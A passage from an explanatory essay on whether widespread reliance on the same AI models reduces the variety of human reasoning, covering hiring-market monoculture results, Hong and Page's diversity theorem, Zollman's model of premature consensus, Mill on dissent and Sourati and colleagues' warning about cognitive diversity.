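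|---|---|---|
| This firm uses an evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gets better results with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with 6.18 instead of the 6.21 it had before.

The general proof relies on two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either one must be better on average than its second choice. A firm must also do better when its rival ranks less accurately. If the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the evaluators, a firm whose rival uses it will prefer its own evaluator, because the evaluator ranks independently. As the algorithm improves, this preference weakens until the firm is indifferent. At that point, the firm does equally well with the algorithm or an evaluator, but it would do better with an evaluator if its rival also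 used one, because the rival would then rank less accurately. The same holds for the rival, so both firms would gain if neither used the algorithm.

The theorem shows that this harm is possible, but it may be small. In the example, each firm loses about half a percent, and only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. With a more accurate algorithm, both firms gain. Kleinberg and Raghavan also give a case where the loss is about 4% and others where sharing an algorithm makes no difference or even helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

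Individual applicants may lose much more. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how many people the models excluded by mistake.

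Hiring differs from most reasoning because two firms can't hire the same person. Doctors, for example, can all prescribe the same drug. The theorem is more relevant where a second identical choice adds little, as when two researchers start the same project or two writers make the same case in a debate.

### Searching, testing and dissent

Variety is most valuable when a group needs only one of its members to succeed. Sourati and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page for the claim that groups of people who reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able individuals. The paper doesn't support a claim that strong, because its evidence is a simulation and a theorem. In the simulation, solvers look for the highest value on a large circle of random numbers. Each solver checks the numbers at three fixed distances ahead, moves if it finds a higher one, and otherwise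 stops. When one solver gets stuck, a teammate continues from the same place. The best solvers tend to use similar distances and get stuck in the same places, so a team of randomly chosen solvers does better on average than a team of the best.

The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, but that wherever one gets stuck, somebody in the population can make progress. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the conclusion follows almost trivially. The theorem's team of top performers consists of copies of a single solver, so they all get stuck in the same places. For each of those places, a large enough random team includes somebody who can make progress.

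The theorem treats ten leading experts as ten copies of one expert. Thompson is right that this makes it a poor guide to teams of human experts. It is more relevant to people who all rely on one AI, since they are closer to being copies.

Hong and Page's solvers can also recognise a better answer as soon as one of them finds it, but real groups often can't. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. The variety among the models could have raised accuracy well above that of the best one, but voting did not reliably pick out the right answers. A group looking for a mathematical proof has less of this problem, because its members can check any proof that one of them finds.

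Groups can also settle on an answer too early. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who choose between two methods and learn from their own and their colleagues' results. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the group agreed sooner but settled on the worse method more often. An unlucky run of results could persuade all of them to abandon the better method, and then nobody collected the evidence that would have changed their minds.

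Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60%. Ten clinics each try the new treatment on five patients and drop it if it cures fewer than half. If each clinic goes by its own results, about three of the ten will drop the new treatment, but the chance that all ten do is about one in 100,000. If they pool their results and decide together, the chance that all ten drop it is about 6%. Pooling is better for patients in the short run, because it raises each clinic's chance of keeping the better treatment from 68% to 94%. But if the pooled decision is wrong, no clinic will still be using the new treatment, so none will discover the mistake from its own results. An AI that gives every clinic the same summary of the results would have much the same effect.

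In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that dissent is useful even when the dissenter is wrong. An unpopular opinion may be true or partly true, and if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view. Mill thought people could come to know a subject only by listening to "persons of every variety of opinion". Where nobody holds the opposing view, he wanted people to imagine an opponent and supply the strongest possible arguments, which an AI can do for anyone. But he also thought people should hear arguments from those who really believe them. An AI that argues either side on request doesn't believe what it argues in this sense, and if many people give up an opinion because of AI, fewer will be left who can defend it sincerely.

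### The warning about cognitive diversity

In March 2026, Sourati and colleagues published a revised version of their paper as an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They argue that language models, if unchecked, will make people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike, and societies less able to solve problems and adapt. Even people who avoid AI may be affected. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati told Grimmett that he would feel pressure to write and think like the people around him if their way came to seem more credible.

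The article's most useful addition to the monoculture argument is that some groups have more to lose than others. Models' answers are closest to the views of Western, educated and relatively rich people, so they lead people towards those views rather than towards a neutral average. For example, Menominee children, who are Native American, often group animals by shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. If both learned from a model that grouped animals by biological category, only the Menominee children would have to change how they group them.

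The evidence that AI narrows people's reasoning is weaker than the evidence about language. Some of it concerns how models reason rather than how people do. In one experiment the article describes, GPT-4o had to classify vehicles by a simple rule with a few exceptions, and it took four times as long to learn the correct labels when it reasoned step by step. This shows that a popular style of reasoning can suit a task badly, but it doesn't show that people pick up the style from models.

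Sourati and colleagues accept that variety has drawbacks. Very different people may struggle to coordinate or understand one another, and a standard language can protect speakers of other dialects from prejudice. Differences can also simply be mistakes. Hossain and colleagues compared majority votes from the three leading models with those from a panel of 11 that included five much weaker ones. On a test where the leading models were far more accurate, the three were right 93.3% of the time and the panel 91.5%. On a second test, where the leading models had only a small advantage, the panel was right 71.3% of the time and the three 68.0%. Adding different models helps when they are about as good as the existing ones, but can hurt when they are much worse.

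Critics of the warning can also point out that schools, books and mass media made people think more alike long before AI. The article replies that readers have to work out for themselves how to apply what a book teaches, whereas a language model can do the reasoning for them. This reply is good when someone hands in an essay that a model wrote, but much weaker when someone argues with a model or asks it for hints, because that person still has to do the reasoning.

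AI can also introduce people to arguments they would never have come across. In the experiments on listing ideas, seeing many AI ideas made people's own ideas more varied when they would otherwise have copied one another. Someone who grows up where everybody holds the same opinion about a tax probably has more to gain from a model than someone whose friends already disagree. In an earlier version of their paper, Sourati and colleagues answer that even small, closed groups develop differences of their own through their members' experiences, and that a system everyone shares could prevent this.

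### Where each side is right

Much of the disagreement disappears once the kind of question is clear.

| Kind of question | Example | Value of variety |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is known and easy to check | What the tax rate is | Low, since most disagreement is error |
| Nobody can check the answer yet | How much the tax will raise next year | High if people's errors differ, low if they already share them |
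| People can recognise a solution once someone finds it | How to close a loophole in the tax | High, because one success is enough |
| A second identical choice adds little | Which effects of the tax to study | High if several options are about equally good |
| The answer depends on values | Whether the tax is fair | High, even for people who keep their view |

Defenders of convergence are right that losing variety does little harm when a question has a known answer. If a model gives the correct tax rate to a million people who would otherwise have guessed, nothing of value is lost. People would also quickly notice a shared mistake about the rate, because anyone can look up the correct one.

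Critics of monoculture are right about searches and untested ideas, where a group needs some people to try what others think unpromising. They are less clearly right about estimates, where the effect depends on how independent people were before they used AI and whether the AI's mistakes differ from theirs. How much harm a mistake does also depends on how easily the group can recover. A group that can notice a failure and still has alternatives can recover within a year, as maize growers did, but one that has forgotten its alternatives would first have to rediscover them.

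People can disagree about whether a tax is fair without any of them being mistaken, so Mill's reasons apply here rather than the arithmetic of shared error. If a model leaves out the best argument on one side, its users will understand the question less well, whichever side they take. And if most of them come to agree after asking the same model, their agreement adds almost nothing to the case for their view.
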